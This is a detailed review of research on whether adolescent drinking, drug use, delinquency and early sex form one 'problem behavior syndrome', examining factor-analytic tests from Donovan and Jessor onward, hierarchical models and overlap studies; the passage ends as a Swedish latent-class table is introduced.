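Whether this misfit is trivial depends on the measure of fit. Most researchers would accept the comparative fit index of about 0.97 but not the RMSEA of about 0.12. The largest error is in the correlation between drunkenness and deviance, which is 0.46 in the data but 0.39 in the model. One factor is a fair summary of the boys' answers, but it clearly doesn't capture their whole structure.

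The largest product pairs drunkenness with deviance and marijuana with other drugs. Two correlated factors would produce this misfit if drinking went with delinquency and the illegal drugs went with each other. Among the 1,444 girls, the three products are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.30, in the same order of size as the boys'. The largest gap between them is about half the boys' and 3.3 standard errors from zero. Because the same discrepancy appears in both sexes, it is hard to dismiss as noise. Donovan and Jessor's subsamples were too small to detect it.

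### One score for all delinquency

Donovan and Jessor entered the deviance scale as one score because the total was more reliable than the single items, many of which varied little from student to student. Using a total is sound practice for measuring delinquency in general, but it assumes that the different acts belong together, which a test of structure ought to examine. Someone who lies to his parents and someone who breaks windows can get the same total, so the analysis cannot show whether theft, truancy and fighting share a factor, however large the sample.

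The scale's reliability also does not show that its items share a single common factor. Its coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items rank people, was 0.8. With 26 items, that value requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.13, so a long list can give a reliable total even if its items have several sources.

Having only one delinquency measure also limits which rival theories the test can exclude. According to a rule in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), if three measures depend on one unobserved variable and a fourth depends on another, all three tetrads are still zero, however the two variables are related. A one-factor model will therefore fit such data perfectly, even though there are two factors.

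The same reasoning applies to five measures when four belong together and one is separate, as is arguably the case in the national survey. If substance use and delinquency are separate but correlated dispositions, each substance measure correlates with the deviance score in proportion to its loading on the substance-use factor, as it would under a single syndrome. In one of the boys' subsamples, the deviance scale had a loading of 0.50. That number could be the strength of its relation to unconventionality or the correlation between delinquency and a factor for substance use alone. None of the eight national tests could distinguish between these two accounts. The tetrads in the full sample are evidence against both, since both require the three products to be equal.

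The Colorado questionnaires of 1971 to 1973 were better designed in this respect. They covered two measures of substance use as well as intercourse and deviance, so their data could in principle show a split between substance use and the other two behaviors. But each group had at most 141 people, which is a small sample for detecting such a split.

### A factor that changes from group to group

Donovan and Jessor's third study followed the Colorado participants into their middle and late twenties, with questionnaires in 1979 and 1981. Intercourse no longer broke any age norm, so Donovan and Jessor replaced it with the number of illicit drugs other than marijuana that a person had used in the past six months. The one-factor model passed all eight tests, though it came close to failing for women in the high school sample in 1979 (a chi-square of 5.9). The factor explained 23.3 to 46.0 percent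 of the variance.

They concluded that the syndrome continues into adulthood. That conclusion needs more than eight separate passes, each of which shows only that some single factor is compatible with one group's answers in one year. If all the passes reflect the same disposition, the same behaviors should be central to it each time, at least roughly. This table lists the behavior with the highest loading for the same four groups of people across the four questionnaires:

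| Group | 1971 (college: 1972) | 1972 (college: 1973) | 1979 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school men | Drunkenness, 0.88 | Deviance, 0.89 | Other drugs, 0.70 | Other drugs, 0.79 |
| High school women | Deviance, 0.64 | Deviance, 0.80 | Other drugs, 0.77 | Other drugs, 0.92 |
| College men | Deviance, 0.55 | Drunkenness, 0.73 | Other drugs, 0.99 | Other drugs, 0.75 |
| College women | Marijuana, 0.66 | Intercourse, 0.74 | Other drugs, 0.61 | Drunkenness, 0.88 |

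Among the 100 college women, the behavior with the highest loading was different each time. In 1973, intercourse had a loading of 0.74 for the women and 0.03 for the men at the same university. A double standard might explain the difference, if people still thought a sexually active woman was breaking a norm but no longer thought so of a man. The theory allows for this, but the common factor would then have different content in the two groups, and counting both results as the same finding would be misleading.

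The most extreme result is for the college men of 1979. Their factor explains 99 percent of the variance in other drug use, about 14 percent each in drunkenness and marijuana use, and almost none in deviance (loading 0.07). Any single question has more measurement error than the 99 percent figure allows. The factor in this group measures little more than the number of drugs a man had recently tried, yet the model's chi-square value of 0.5 was one of the best fits in the article.

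Loadings from groups of about 100 people are imprecise, so some of this instability must be sampling error. But sampling error can hardly explain all of it, because among the same 102 high school boys, the correlation between drunkenness and marijuana use fell from 0.67 in 1971 to 0.25 in 1972. Students could report any number from 0 to 99, so a few very heavy users may have strongly influenced the correlation, and a change in their habits could then move every loading.

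Donovan and Jessor noticed that the loadings varied considerably between the two school-age years. They found more agreement among the young adults, for whom other drug use had the highest loading in seven of the eight analyses. But three of the four measures at that age concerned alcohol or drugs. Those measures would be expected to produce a factor centered on drug use, whether or not the young adults were unconventional in any wider sense.

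### From a common factor to unconventionality

Factor analysis doesn't show what a factor represents. Donovan and Jessor acknowledged that correlational data can only suggest the underlying cause, and they proposed unconventionality as that cause based on evidence from outside the factor analyses of the problem behaviors.

Part of that evidence came from an index that combined religiosity, intolerance of deviance, conservative attitudes and the conventionality of a person's friends. When the index was added to the behaviors, it loaded strongly in the opposite direction in all 12 analyses, and a single factor still fit in 10. This is better evidence than the fit of the behaviors alone because it ties the factor to attitudes and surroundings. It is weaker than it seems, though, because the index also counts how few of a person's friends use or approve of drugs. Like the proximal variables of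 the 1977 theory, such an item is bound to correlate with drug use, whatever the reason.

They also added conventional behavior, which should have negative loadings if the factor runs from conventional to unconventional. In the national data, the loadings were negative. But when church attendance and school performance joined the five problem behaviors in eight new random subsamples, the chi-square test rejected one factor in three of the four male groups and one of the four female groups. Donovan and Jessor reported this in a footnote and suggested that conforming behavior may form a second, correlated factor for the men. In the Colorado school and college data, one factor passed seven of eight such tests, but the only conventional behavior with statistically significant loadings was church attendance in the college sample. A good fit does little to show what the factor is when two of the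 behaviors are nearly unrelated to it.

They conceded that relying on self-report throughout may have made a single factor easier to find. In its defense, they cited studies that had compared adolescents' answers with police records, peer reports and polygraph results, and noted that self-reported grades correlated at 0.8 with school records. These checks make widespread lying unlikely, but moderate differences in candor could still have produced common-method variance.

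Donovan and Jessor listed other reasons why the behaviors might go together. Young people may treat them as interchangeable ways of reaching the same goal. They may learn them together and keep doing them together. They may also have the chance to do them all on the same occasion, such as an unchaperoned party where friends drink, smoke, use marijuana and pair off, and expect everyone else to do the same.

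The explanations have different practical consequences. Donovan and Jessor recommended that prevention programs widen their focus from single behaviors to the whole syndrome. That is good advice if a shared disposition causes the behaviors. But if the party is responsible, a parent who stays home on Saturday night might reduce several of them without making anyone more conventional. The factor analyses do not favor any of these explanations, and Donovan and Jessor recognized this when they called for research on the alternatives.

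### The replication with students of 1985

Donovan, Jessor and Costa (1988) repeated the test in *Syndrome of problem behavior in adolescence* with new students, 13 years after the 1972 questionnaires. Marijuana had become more acceptable, drunk driving less acceptable, and attitudes toward sex more permissive. If the behaviors had gone together only because of the norms of 1972, they might no longer have done so.

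The team sampled students in grades 7 to 12 from the 11 secondary schools of a district in northeastern Colorado. It wrote to 3,010 parents, 55 percent of whom consented, and 1,588 students filled out an anonymous questionnaire. The analysis used the 162 boys and 226 girls in the two highest grades who had answered all the questions. It covered the same four behaviors as the 1972 high school analyses but measured them somewhat differently, with a deviance scale of 10 items instead of 26, for example.

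| | Boys, 1985 | Girls, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Marijuana | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Deviance scale | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Intercourse | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Variance explained | 47.5% | 37.4% |
| Chi-square (cutoff 5.99) | 1.4 | 2.5 |

This is the best evidence for one factor in either article. The groups are larger than before and the correlations are stronger (0.35 to 0.57 among the boys), so the test is more likely to reject a wrong model. The four behaviors also rank in the same order for both sexes, so boys and girls seem to share a factor in a way that the college men and women of 1973 did not. The model still fit when Donovan and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question about intercourse with a measure of its frequency over the past year.

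It is less clear whether the 1985 factor was the same as the 1972 factor. In 1972 the deviance scale had the highest loading for both sexes, and drunkenness had the lowest loading for girls, at 0.31. By 1985 drunkenness was the behavior most closely tied to the factor for everyone. The meaning of drunkenness may have changed as public concern about alcohol grew, or the small groups of 1972 may have given unreliable loadings. Because the measures differed between the two years, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

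Donovan and colleagues again interpreted the factor as unconventionality. The personality and environment variables of problem behavior theory accounted for 64 percent of the variance in the number of problem behaviors boys engaged in and 50 percent for girls (multiple correlations of 0.80 and 0.71).

They pointed out two likely sources of bias that work in opposite directions. Students whose parents consented were probably more conventional than the rest, so the extremes of problem behavior were missing and the correlations came out too low. Self-report probably made the correlations too high. How far the two biases cancel out is unknown. More than half the variance in both sexes lay outside the factor, which they attributed to measurement error and to differences in what each behavior means to adolescents and how much their friends support it.

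The replication has the same main weakness as the 1985 tests. The same research group conducted it in the same state, using the same kind of questionnaire and again a single score for delinquency. In both articles, the researchers tested whether one factor fit the problem behaviors acceptably, but they did not test whether two correlated factors fit the same behaviors better.

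## 1988 to 2016: several correlated factors and a general factor above them

Researchers outside Jessor's group soon compared the one-factor model with alternatives and reached different conclusions. In 2005, Reitz and colleagues listed seven publications that favored one factor, including two from Jessor's group, and two that favored several. The psychologist Albert Farrell was on both lists because he and his colleagues had found one factor in 1992 and three in 2000. When studies found several factors, the factors usually correlated, so many researchers placed a general problem-behavior factor above them. This hierarchical model is a compromise that keeps both the syndrome and the differences between behaviors, but some of the studies that support it could not have produced evidence against it.

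### Lasting differences in general and in single behaviors

In most of Donovan and Jessor's analyses, one factor left more than half of the variance in behavior unexplained. Some of the remainder may be random error in the answers, and some may come from lasting influences on one behavior alone, such as a father who drinks with his son. A single survey can't distinguish the two. Osgood, Bachman and colleagues (1988) addressed this problem in *The generality of deviance in late adolescence and early adulthood* by separating the stability of a general tendency from the stability of each behavior.

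Suppose that different behaviors have nothing in common except a general tendency. Drinking in one survey can then predict marijuana use in a later survey only because the general tendency persists:

correlation of drinking now with marijuana use later = λ₁ × λ₂ × stability of the general tendency

Stability here means the correlation between people's positions on the general tendency in the two surveys. Drinking can also predict later drinking for another reason, which is that something specific to drinking persists:

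correlation of drinking now with drinking later = λ₁² × stability of the general tendency + lasting part of drinking's specific variance

In an invented example, drinking has a loading of 0.8 on the general tendency, marijuana use has a loading of 0.7, and the general tendency has a stability of 0.75. Drinking should then correlate at 0.42 with later marijuana use. The general tendency alone would produce a correlation of 0.48 between drinking and later drinking. If the observed correlation is 0.66, the other 0.18 must come from influences on drinking alone. Drinking's specific variance is 0.36, so half of it lasts, and the rest is error or short-lived circumstances.

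Osgood and colleagues found stability over time both in the general factor and in the parts of specific behaviors that it doesn't explain. Jessor's theory predicts the general stability. The specific stability means that some of the variance outside the common factor is not noise, and that a theory of general deviance leaves out some lasting causes of drinking or theft. However, people may also have lasting habits in how they answer a particular question, and these would look like specific stability too.

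Ullman and Newcomb (1999), in *Transition From Adolescent to Adult*, examined change over 16 years in both general deviance and its components, which were licit drug use, illicit drug use, social conformity and criminal activities. The general tendency and the components need not change in the same way or have the same predictors. For example, a young man's overall deviance may decline while his drinking rises because he can now buy alcohol legally.

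### Two, three and seven factors

*Structure of problem behaviors in preadolescence* (Gillmore, 1991) found several related factors. The questionnaire covered school misconduct in some detail, with statements such as "I have been sent out of class for misbehavior". Because the factors were related, a single general factor might still underlie them.

McGee and Newcomb examined that possibility over a wider age range in 1992. According to Reitz and colleagues, McGee and Newcomb found that the syndrome was meaningful from early adolescence into adulthood as a second-order factor, but not as a first-order factor, which would influence every behavior directly.

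The largest early hierarchical study was *The Structure of Self-reported Aggression, Drug Use, and Delinquent Behaviors* (White, Farrell and colleagues, 2000). In it, 988 urban and 1,895 rural middle school students completed the Problem Behavior Frequency Scale, which asks how often they do various things. Their answers supported separate factors for aggression, drug use and delinquency, with a general factor above them. The results were broadly the same for boys and girls and for urban and rural students. Physical and nonphysical aggression did not need separate factors. White and colleagues concluded that researchers should score the three kinds of behavior separately, whereas Donovan and Jessor had recommended treating the syndrome as a whole.

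Zhang, Welte and Wieczorek reported a similar structure in 2002 for an older group, 625 males aged 16 to 19 from the Buffalo area of New York, with poorer families overrepresented. In each of two survey waves, separate factors for drinking, drug use and delinquency fit the data significantly better than one factor. The three factors correlated highly, and a second-order factor explained most of the variance in each. The researchers also measured what they called psychopathic state, which strongly predicted all three kinds of behavior. It predicted later behavior less well once they accounted for the tendency of each kind of behavior to persist.

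A 2004 analysis used two household samples from the Buffalo area and added gambling to alcohol misuse, other drug use and delinquency. Four freely correlated factors fit better than a model with one general factor above them, for both females and males. In 2007, researchers compared 33,066 youths from Maine and Oregon with 8,500 from the Australian state of Victoria and settled on two factors, substance use and delinquency.

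In *Health problem behaviors in Iranian adolescents*, Eslami, Ghofranipour and colleagues (2010) found seven factors. They surveyed 885 high school students in the suburbs of Tehran with a translated version of a questionnaire based on Jessor's theory. Five of the factors were hard drugs, cigarettes, hookah smoking, alcohol and delinquency. The other two were low self-concept and emotional distress, which Jessor's theory does not count as problem behaviors.

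Other researchers continued to find a single syndrome. *The structure of problem behaviour among Ontario high school students* (Vingilis and Adlaf, 1990) added risky driving to drinking, problem drinking, drug use and delinquency. Vingilis and Adlaf judged the correlations systematic and strong enough to imply a syndrome. *Modeling problem behaviors in a nationally representative sample of adolescents* (O'Connor, Dolphin and colleagues, 2016) used a survey of 6,062 Irish adolescents. Problem behaviors such as alcohol and drug use loaded significantly on one factor for both sexes. Social background, perceived environment and personality together explained over 40 percent of the variance in problem behavior.

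| Study | Year | Participants | Behaviors covered | Structure supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osgood and colleagues | 1988 | People followed from late adolescence into early adulthood | Various forms of deviance | General tendency plus lasting specific parts |
| Vingilis and Adlaf | 1990 | Ontario high school students | Drinking, problem drinking, drugs, risky driving, delinquency | One syndrome |
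| Gillmore | 1991 | Preadolescents | Various, including school misconduct | Several related factors |
| McGee and Newcomb | 1992 | Early adolescence to adulthood | Various forms of deviance | General factor at the second order only |
| White and colleagues | 2000 | 988 urban and 1,895 rural middle school students | Aggression, drugs, delinquency | Three factors, one general factor above |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2002 | 625 males aged 16 to 19, Buffalo | Drinking, drugs, delinquency | Three factors, one general factor above |
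| Buffalo household samples | 2004 | Adolescents and young adults | Gambling, alcohol, drugs, delinquency | Four correlated factors; general factor fits less well |
| Maine, Oregon and Victoria | 2007 | 41,566 youths aged 12 to 17 | Substance use, delinquency | Two factors |
| Eslami and colleagues | 2010 | 885 students aged 15 to 19, Tehran suburbs | Four kinds of substance use, delinquency, two emotional scales | Seven factors, general factors above |
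| O'Connor and colleagues | 2016 | 6,062 Irish adolescents aged 12 to 19 | Various, including alcohol and drugs | One factor |

### Why the number of factors varies

The number of factors depends partly on how finely a questionnaire divides behavior. White and colleagues found one factor for aggression in 2000. A later version of the same questionnaire, which 1,263 students at three urban middle schools filled out, yielded separate factors for physical aggression, relational aggression (harming someone's friendships or reputation), and online aggression.

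In the Iranian study, Eslami and colleagues asked three questions about each of several substances. When they assigned all the substance questions to a single factor, the chi-square value in one half of the sample rose from 1,203.5 to 3,657.3, with only 15 more degrees of freedom, and the RMSEA rose from 0.033 to 0.087. By these figures, substance use is itself more than one factor. But answers to three questions about hookah smoking are bound to correlate more with one another than with answers about alcohol, if only because someone who has never smoked a hookah must answer all three the same way. Researchers who ask several questions about each behavior will therefore probably find a factor for each.

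Adding questions up into scales hides distinctions among them. If researchers enter one total each for aggression, drug use and delinquency, the analysis has three measures, and one factor will fit almost any positive correlations among them. If they enter the separate questions instead, the same adolescents may show three factors with a general one above. These can be two descriptions of the same data, because the general factor in the second analysis accounts for the same relations between kinds of behavior as the single factor in the first. For instance, one research team followed 523 adolescents for 18 months and treated substance use, antisocial behavior, academic failure and risky sexual behavior as parts of one problem-behavior construct. This is consistent with a study that finds several factors among individual questions about drugs.

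Age is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. Problem behaviors might be less correlated in preadolescents, who have had little time to try most of them, but Zhang and colleagues also found several factors among 16- to 19-year-olds. Age may matter more for particular behaviors. In *Unique developmental trajectories of risk behaviors in adolescence*, alcohol use had loadings of only 0.18, 0.17 and 0.12 on the common factor at ages 16, 19 and 22. The factor explained at most about 3 percent of the variance in alcohol use, and the model fit acceptably only after the researchers removed alcohol.

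The later samples were also much larger than Donovan and Jessor's, which makes it easier to reject a one-factor model. But O'Connor and colleagues found support for one factor with more than 6,000 participants, so sample size does not fully explain the different results.

To show that one factor is enough, researchers also have to test fairly whether a model with several factors fits better. Significant loadings on one factor are not sufficient evidence, and they are easy to obtain in a large survey because with 6,062 people even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant. In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a study of psychiatric symptoms, every loading in the one-factor model was positive and significant, with an average of 0.48, yet the comparative fit index was only 0.75. With three factors it rose to 0.92. A researcher who had looked only at the loadings would have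 concluded that the symptoms formed a single syndrome.

### Three correlations and three loadings

When researchers find three specific factors in a single survey, they cannot use fit to show that a general factor lies above them. To see why, take aggression, drug use and delinquency. The correlated-factors model estimates the three correlations among these factors freely. The second-order model replaces the correlations with three loadings on a general factor, a for aggression, b for drug use and c for delinquency:

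aggression with drug use = a × b

aggression with delinquency = a × c

drug use with delinquency = b × c

There are three equations and three unknowns, so the loadings can reproduce the correlations exactly. Revelle (2009), in *SEM model testing with identical goodness of fits (2)*, gave this argument to a researcher puzzled that both models fit equally well. To find the loading for aggression, one multiplies the two correlations that involve aggression, divides by the remaining one and takes the square root. If the correlations are 0.42, 0.56 and 0.48, in the order of the equations, the loadings are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. If they are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.45, the loadings are about 0.58, 0.52 and 0.87. The general factor fits both sets perfectly, whatever process produced them.

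A general factor can fail to account for three positive correlations only in unusual cases. Suppose that delinquency correlates at 0.7 with both aggression and drug use, but aggression and drug use correlate at only 0.2. Delinquency's loading on the general factor would then be about 1.57, which is impossible because the factor would have to explain more than 100% of delinquency's variance. Three positive correlations of similar size never cause this problem. Researchers can therefore expect most studies of adolescents to produce a plausible-looking general factor, even before they collect the data.

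*Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (2023) provides an example of this equal fit from another field. It reports several models for an eight-item privacy questionnaire, whose items have 28 correlations. The model with three correlated factors estimates 11 parameters (eight loadings and three correlations), which leaves 17 degrees of freedom. The second-order model also estimates 11 (eight loadings on the specific factors and three on the general factor). Both models have a chi-square of 22.77. The fit is worse with two factors (88.98) and far worse with one (732.43). The researchers chose the second-order model based on these comparisons, but the comparisons only favor three factors over one or two and give no reason to add a general factor.

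All 17 degrees of freedom come from the relation of the items to the three specific factors, as Jorgensen (2020) explained in *identification in second-order model* to a researcher with a similar question. The part of the model that concerns the general factor has none, so the data could not have contradicted it. Jorgensen added that testing this part would require a stronger assumption, such as equal loadings. For problem behavior, that would mean that aggression, drug use and delinquency are equally central to unconventionality, so that all three correlations are equal. Jessor's theory does not predict this, and passing such a test would not prove much. In *Looking beyond seeing*, a study of spatial ability, the researchers required two specific factors to have the same leftover variance, which gave them one degree of freedom. The fit did not become significantly worse. This supports the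 equality they imposed, but three correlated factors with no general cause could also satisfy it.

This problem affects two of the main hierarchical studies, because White and colleagues had three specific factors and Zhang and colleagues had three in each wave. White and colleagues' higher-order model was certain to fit as well as the model with three correlated factors. Its fit therefore doesn't support Reitz and colleagues' suggestion that each behavior is partly a manifestation of a general tendency, which they based on the higher-order model fitting "equally well". Zhang and colleagues found that the general factor explained most of the variance in drinking, drug use and delinquency, but this only restates the high correlations among the three.

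Reitz and colleagues' own hierarchical model is weaker still, because it has only two specific factors, one for externalizing problems such as delinquency and aggression and one for internalizing problems such as anxiety. The single correlation between two factors cannot determine both of their loadings on a general factor. For example, a correlation of 0.36 could be 0.6 × 0.6 or 0.9 × 0.4. As Edward Rigdon explains in an exchange with another researcher (Grosz and Rigdon, 2014, *second order model*), the researcher must then impose a further constraint, which again makes the model equivalent to one with correlated factors. Reitz and colleagues nevertheless reported that the hierarchical model represented their data best. It could fit better than a plain two-factor model only if the plain model did not let the two factors correlate, or differed in some other way unrelated to the general factor.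 If the plain model left out the correlation, the comparison shows only that externalizing and internalizing problems tend to occur together.

Despite the equivalence, White and colleagues' evidence that drug use, aggression and delinquency are distinct still counts against the one-factor model, as does Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three factors with one. But finding several correlated factors does not refute a shared disposition, because with three factors the data cannot show whether such a disposition exists.

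### What a fourth factor, later surveys and outside measures add

With more specific factors, the number of correlations grows faster than the number of loadings, and the general factor has to make predictions that can fail:

| Specific factors | Correlations among them | Loadings on the general factor | Predictions that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None, and the loadings have no unique solution |
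| 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 14 |

If a single general factor accounts for the correlations among problem behaviors, the correlation between any two behaviors is the product of their loadings on that factor. Suppose aggression, drug use and delinquency have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and researchers add gambling, which correlates at 0.35 with aggression. Gambling's loading must then be 0.5, so it must correlate at 0.30 with drug use and 0.40 with delinquency. If gambling correlates only weakly with drug use, a single general factor cannot explain all the correlations. Replication Index's *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022) notes that a model with a single higher-order factor will often not fit the data.

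The 2004 analysis of the Buffalo household samples was a test of this kind, and the general-factor model fit worse than the model with freely correlated factors in every group. A likely reason is that alcohol misuse and other drug use share something beyond general deviance. However, the model with freely correlated factors can never fit worse than the more restricted general-factor model, and in a large sample even a small difference in fit can be statistically significant. The result is evidence that general deviance does not explain all the relations among the four behaviors, though it could still explain many of them.

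Eslami and colleagues split their Iranian sample in two and fit two models to each half. The first had seven freely correlated factors, and the second added two general factors above the seven, one for internalizing and one for externalizing problems. A new calculation from their published values shows how much the general factors worsened the fit. In the first half of the sample, chi-square rose from 405.3 to 487.0, an increase of 81.7 for 13 additional degrees of freedom. In the second half, it rose by 42.8. If the general factors were right, the increase would exceed 22.4 in only 5 percent of samples. The published values include a correction for skewed answers, so simple subtraction is only approximate, but the excess is large in both halves.

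Eslami and colleagues accepted the hierarchical model because its overall fit was good, with an RMSEA of 0.048 in one half and 0.037 in the other. Those figures average the misfit over 244 degrees of freedom, of which 231 concern how the questions relate to the seven specific factors. Applying the same formula to the 13 that concern the general factors gives about 0.11 and 0.07. The overall fit can therefore look good even when the general factors fit poorly. The two general factors correlated at 0.87, and Eslami and colleagues then replaced them with one. A model with a single general factor is a stricter version of the same model, so it cannot fit the same data better.

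There is also reason to be careful with these data, because hard drug use correlated with hookah smoking at 0.36 in one half of the sample and at 0.71 in the other. Sampling variation is unlikely to produce such a gap with more than 400 students in each half. A few heavy users may have strongly influenced the correlations, or the published table may contain an error.

Repeated surveys can test a general factor even when there are only three specific ones. Two surveys of aggression, drug use and delinquency yield nine correlations across time. Three relate a behavior to itself and may reflect stability specific to that behavior. The other six relate one behavior to a different one later. Under the general-factor model, each of these six must equal the product of two loadings and the stability of the general tendency. The loadings are already known from the correlations within each survey,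 so only the stability has to be estimated, which leaves five predictions that can fail. For example, if drug use led to delinquency but delinquency did not lead to drug use, drug use would predict later delinquency more strongly than the model allows. A single survey cannot reveal this. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) shows that when two factors influence each other, one wave of data cannot distinguish that influence from an underlying common factor. Zhang and colleagues' two waves are the kind of data needed to test the general factor this way.

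Measures of things other than problem behavior provide another test. If such a measure is related to the three factors only through the general factor, its correlations with the three must be proportional to their loadings on the general factor, as with single behaviors in the one-factor model. White and colleagues found that peer pressure for drug use and attitudes favoring aggression were associated with the general factor but also had specific associations with the corresponding kinds of behavior, so the general factor did not account for all of the relations. Such specific associations are unsurprising for measures explicitly about drugs or aggression. Distal variables such as parental support would provide a more demanding test of Jessor's theory.

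An outside measure is even more useful if it comes from someone other than the adolescent. In a later evaluation of the same questionnaire with 5,532 adolescents, Farrell, Sullivan and colleagues also asked teachers to rate the students' behavior. If a general factor from the students' own answers predicts what teachers report, it must reflect more than differences in how candidly the students answered.

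### What each side can claim

The kinds of problem behavior are related in every one of these studies, from Ontario to Tehran, and have similar correlates, as those who believe in a syndrome say. Griffin, Botvin and Scheier (2003), for example, found that largely the same factors predicted aggression, delinquency and substance use among 5,442 New York sixth graders. Unconventionality should produce similar predictors, but a neighborhood with little supervision and plenty of drugs could too.

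The measurement evidence favors several factors. When researchers ask enough questions about each kind of behavior and test several factors against one, they generally find that one is not enough. The extra factors are unlikely to be only a by-product of similarly worded questions, because each kind of behavior has some stability of its own over time, and White and colleagues found links with peer pressure and attitudes that were specific to particular behaviors. The exact number of factors is less certain because it changes with the questionnaire.

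The hierarchical model remains a convenient way to describe correlated kinds of behavior, but the evidence that it reflects an actual general disposition is much weaker than the number of supporting studies suggests. Only the studies in Buffalo and Tehran had enough specific factors for a real test, and in both, a general factor reproduced the relations among those factors only approximately.

The general factor may also be fairly weak. *International Perspectives on the Covariation Among Adolescent Risk Behaviors* reports correlations from 125 countries. The strongest correlation, between drinking and smoking, was about 0.36, and the average correlations for four groups of countries ranged from 0.15 to 0.24. If a single factor with equal loadings produced these averages, it would explain 15 to 24 percent of the variance in each behavior. The rest would come from measurement error or from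 causes that a program aimed only at general unconventionality would not address.

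## 1990 to 2025: which adolescents and which behaviors fit the syndrome

A factor describes correlations across a population, but a school counselor may want to know whether a particular boy who drinks heavily probably steals and skips school as well. In "Where is the syndrome?" (2004), Teena Willoughby, Heather Chalmers and Michael Busseri examined co-occurrence, the extent to which the same adolescents engage in several problem behaviors. Garnefski and Diekstra (1997), in *"Comorbidity" of Behavioral, Emotional, and Cognitive Problems in Adolescence*, had similarly used a survey of 11,516 Dutch students aged 12 to 18 to distinguish problems that reflect a common factor, problems that occur together in the same student, and problems that occur alone.

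### How much overlap a correlation implies

Suppose that 20 percent of adolescents get drunk regularly, 20 percent steal, and the two behaviors correlate at 0.35. When two yes-or-no behaviors are equally common, a simple formula gives the share of those who do one and also do the other:

share who also do the second = prevalence + correlation × (1 − prevalence) = 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.48

Among 1,000 adolescents, the numbers are:

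| | Steal | Do not steal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get drunk | 96 | 104 | 200 |
| Do not get drunk | 104 | 696 | 800 |

The drinkers are almost four times as likely to steal as the others (48 percent against 13), but slightly more than half of them don't steal. The example is fairly typical. *The correlates and course of multiple health risk behaviour in adolescence* reports that correlations between risk behaviors usually range from 0.03 to 0.6. If 20 percent of adolescents engage in each behavior, this means that 22 to 68 percent of those who engage in one also engage in the other.

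The overlap shrinks further with more behaviors. If four behaviors are each this common, each pair correlates at 0.35, and a single normally distributed factor explains all the correlations, only about a fifth of the adolescents who do one of the four do all of them. Low overlap is therefore compatible with the one-factor model, though it counts against the idea of a distinct type of adolescent who does everything.

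### Delinquents in Denver, Pittsburgh and Rochester

David Huizinga and colleagues measured the overlap in three American cities for a 2000 bulletin from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP). The three projects followed about 4,000 children, aged 7 to 15 when the research began in 1987 and 1988. The Denver children came from high-risk neighborhoods, and the Pittsburgh team included the most disruptive 30 percent of the boys it had screened.

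The researchers counted a problem as persistent if it occurred in at least two of the first three years. Serious delinquency meant serious assault or serious property crime. Drug use included marijuana but not alcohol. School problems meant grades of D or F or dropping out, and mental health problems meant a score in the top 10 percent for symptoms. The results for boys were:

| | Denver | Pittsburgh | Rochester |
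|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquents who were also drug users | 34% | 36% | 44% |
| Drug users who were also delinquents | 56% | 70% | 54% |
| Delinquents with none of the other three problems | 55% | 56% | 39% |
| Delinquents with all of the other three problems | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.6% |

Given the prevalence of each behavior, these percentages imply correlations between delinquency and drug use of about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.37, close to the 0.35 in the invented example. Researchers who saw only the correlations could reasonably report a clear association, even though most of the delinquent boys did not persistently use drugs and hardly any had all four problems.

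For girls, whom the researchers studied only in Denver and Rochester, OJJDP describes the pattern as the opposite of the boys'. Nearly half of the delinquent girls used drugs, but only 20 to 23 percent of the drug-using girls were delinquent. Both percentages have the same numerator, the number of girls who do both, so they differ only because their denominators differ. About 5 percent of the girls were persistent delinquents and 11 to 12 percent were drug users, whereas among boys delinquency was more common than drug use. The reversal reflects how rare serious delinquency is among girls, and it would appear even if the two behaviors had the same causes in both sexes.

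The strict cut-offs probably reduced the overlap. In Denver, 28 percent of boys committed serious offenses in just one of the three years, and the analysis counts them as nondelinquents. Some of them may also have used drugs in that year.

### What predicts a behavior and what links two behaviors

Even when behaviors overlap, the factors that best predict each one may not explain the overlap. Busseri, Willoughby and Chalmers (2007), in *A Rationale and Method for Examining Reasons for Linkages Among Adolescent Risk Behaviors*, distinguish predictive factors, which explain why some adolescents engage in a behavior more than others, from linkage factors, which may explain why two behaviors go together.

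Suppose, using invented numbers, that weak parental supervision correlates at 0.3 with both drinking and theft. It then explains 9 percent of the variance in each behavior. It can also account for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the 0.35 correlation between them, or about a quarter. Suppose also that living near a store with careless clerks correlates at 0.5 with theft and not at all with drinking. It would explain 25 percent of the variance in theft but none of the correlation between theft and drinking.

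The large multiple correlations that the Jessors reported in 1977 are evidence that their variables predict problem behavior. Having friends who smoke marijuana, for example, can add a good deal to the explained variance in marijuana use without explaining why marijuana users steal. Busseri and colleagues observe that researchers had proposed several theories of why risk behaviors are linked but had not tested them directly.

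### Sorting adolescents into latent classes

Factor analysis places every adolescent on a continuous scale. *Latent class analysis* instead assumes that the population consists of a few unobserved groups, each with its own typical level of every behavior. It also assumes that the behaviors are unrelated within each group and correlate in the population only because the groups' levels differ. Researchers fit models with two, three, four or more classes and usually keep the one with the lowest value on an index such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the model fits better and rises as it becomes more complex.

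Researchers in New Zealand applied the method to 739 adolescents aged 15 in 1994 and settled on four classes. About 85 percent had no problems and 3 percent had multiple problems, with similar figures for boys and girls, which left about 12 percent in the other two classes. The predominant problems were early sexual activity, alcohol abuse and cannabis use among girls, and antisocial and law-breaking behavior among boys. The general-deviance group, those with multiple problems, contained only about a fifth of the adolescents with problems.

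Björklund and colleagues found an even smaller multiproblem group in Sweden. In 2017 they surveyed ninth graders from 343 randomly selected schools, and two years later, when the students were 17 or 18, 4,013 of them answered a second questionnaire. The classes rest on the 3,821 who answered all the questions about drinking, drugs and crime. The table gives the average score for each class, with the range of each scale in brackets:

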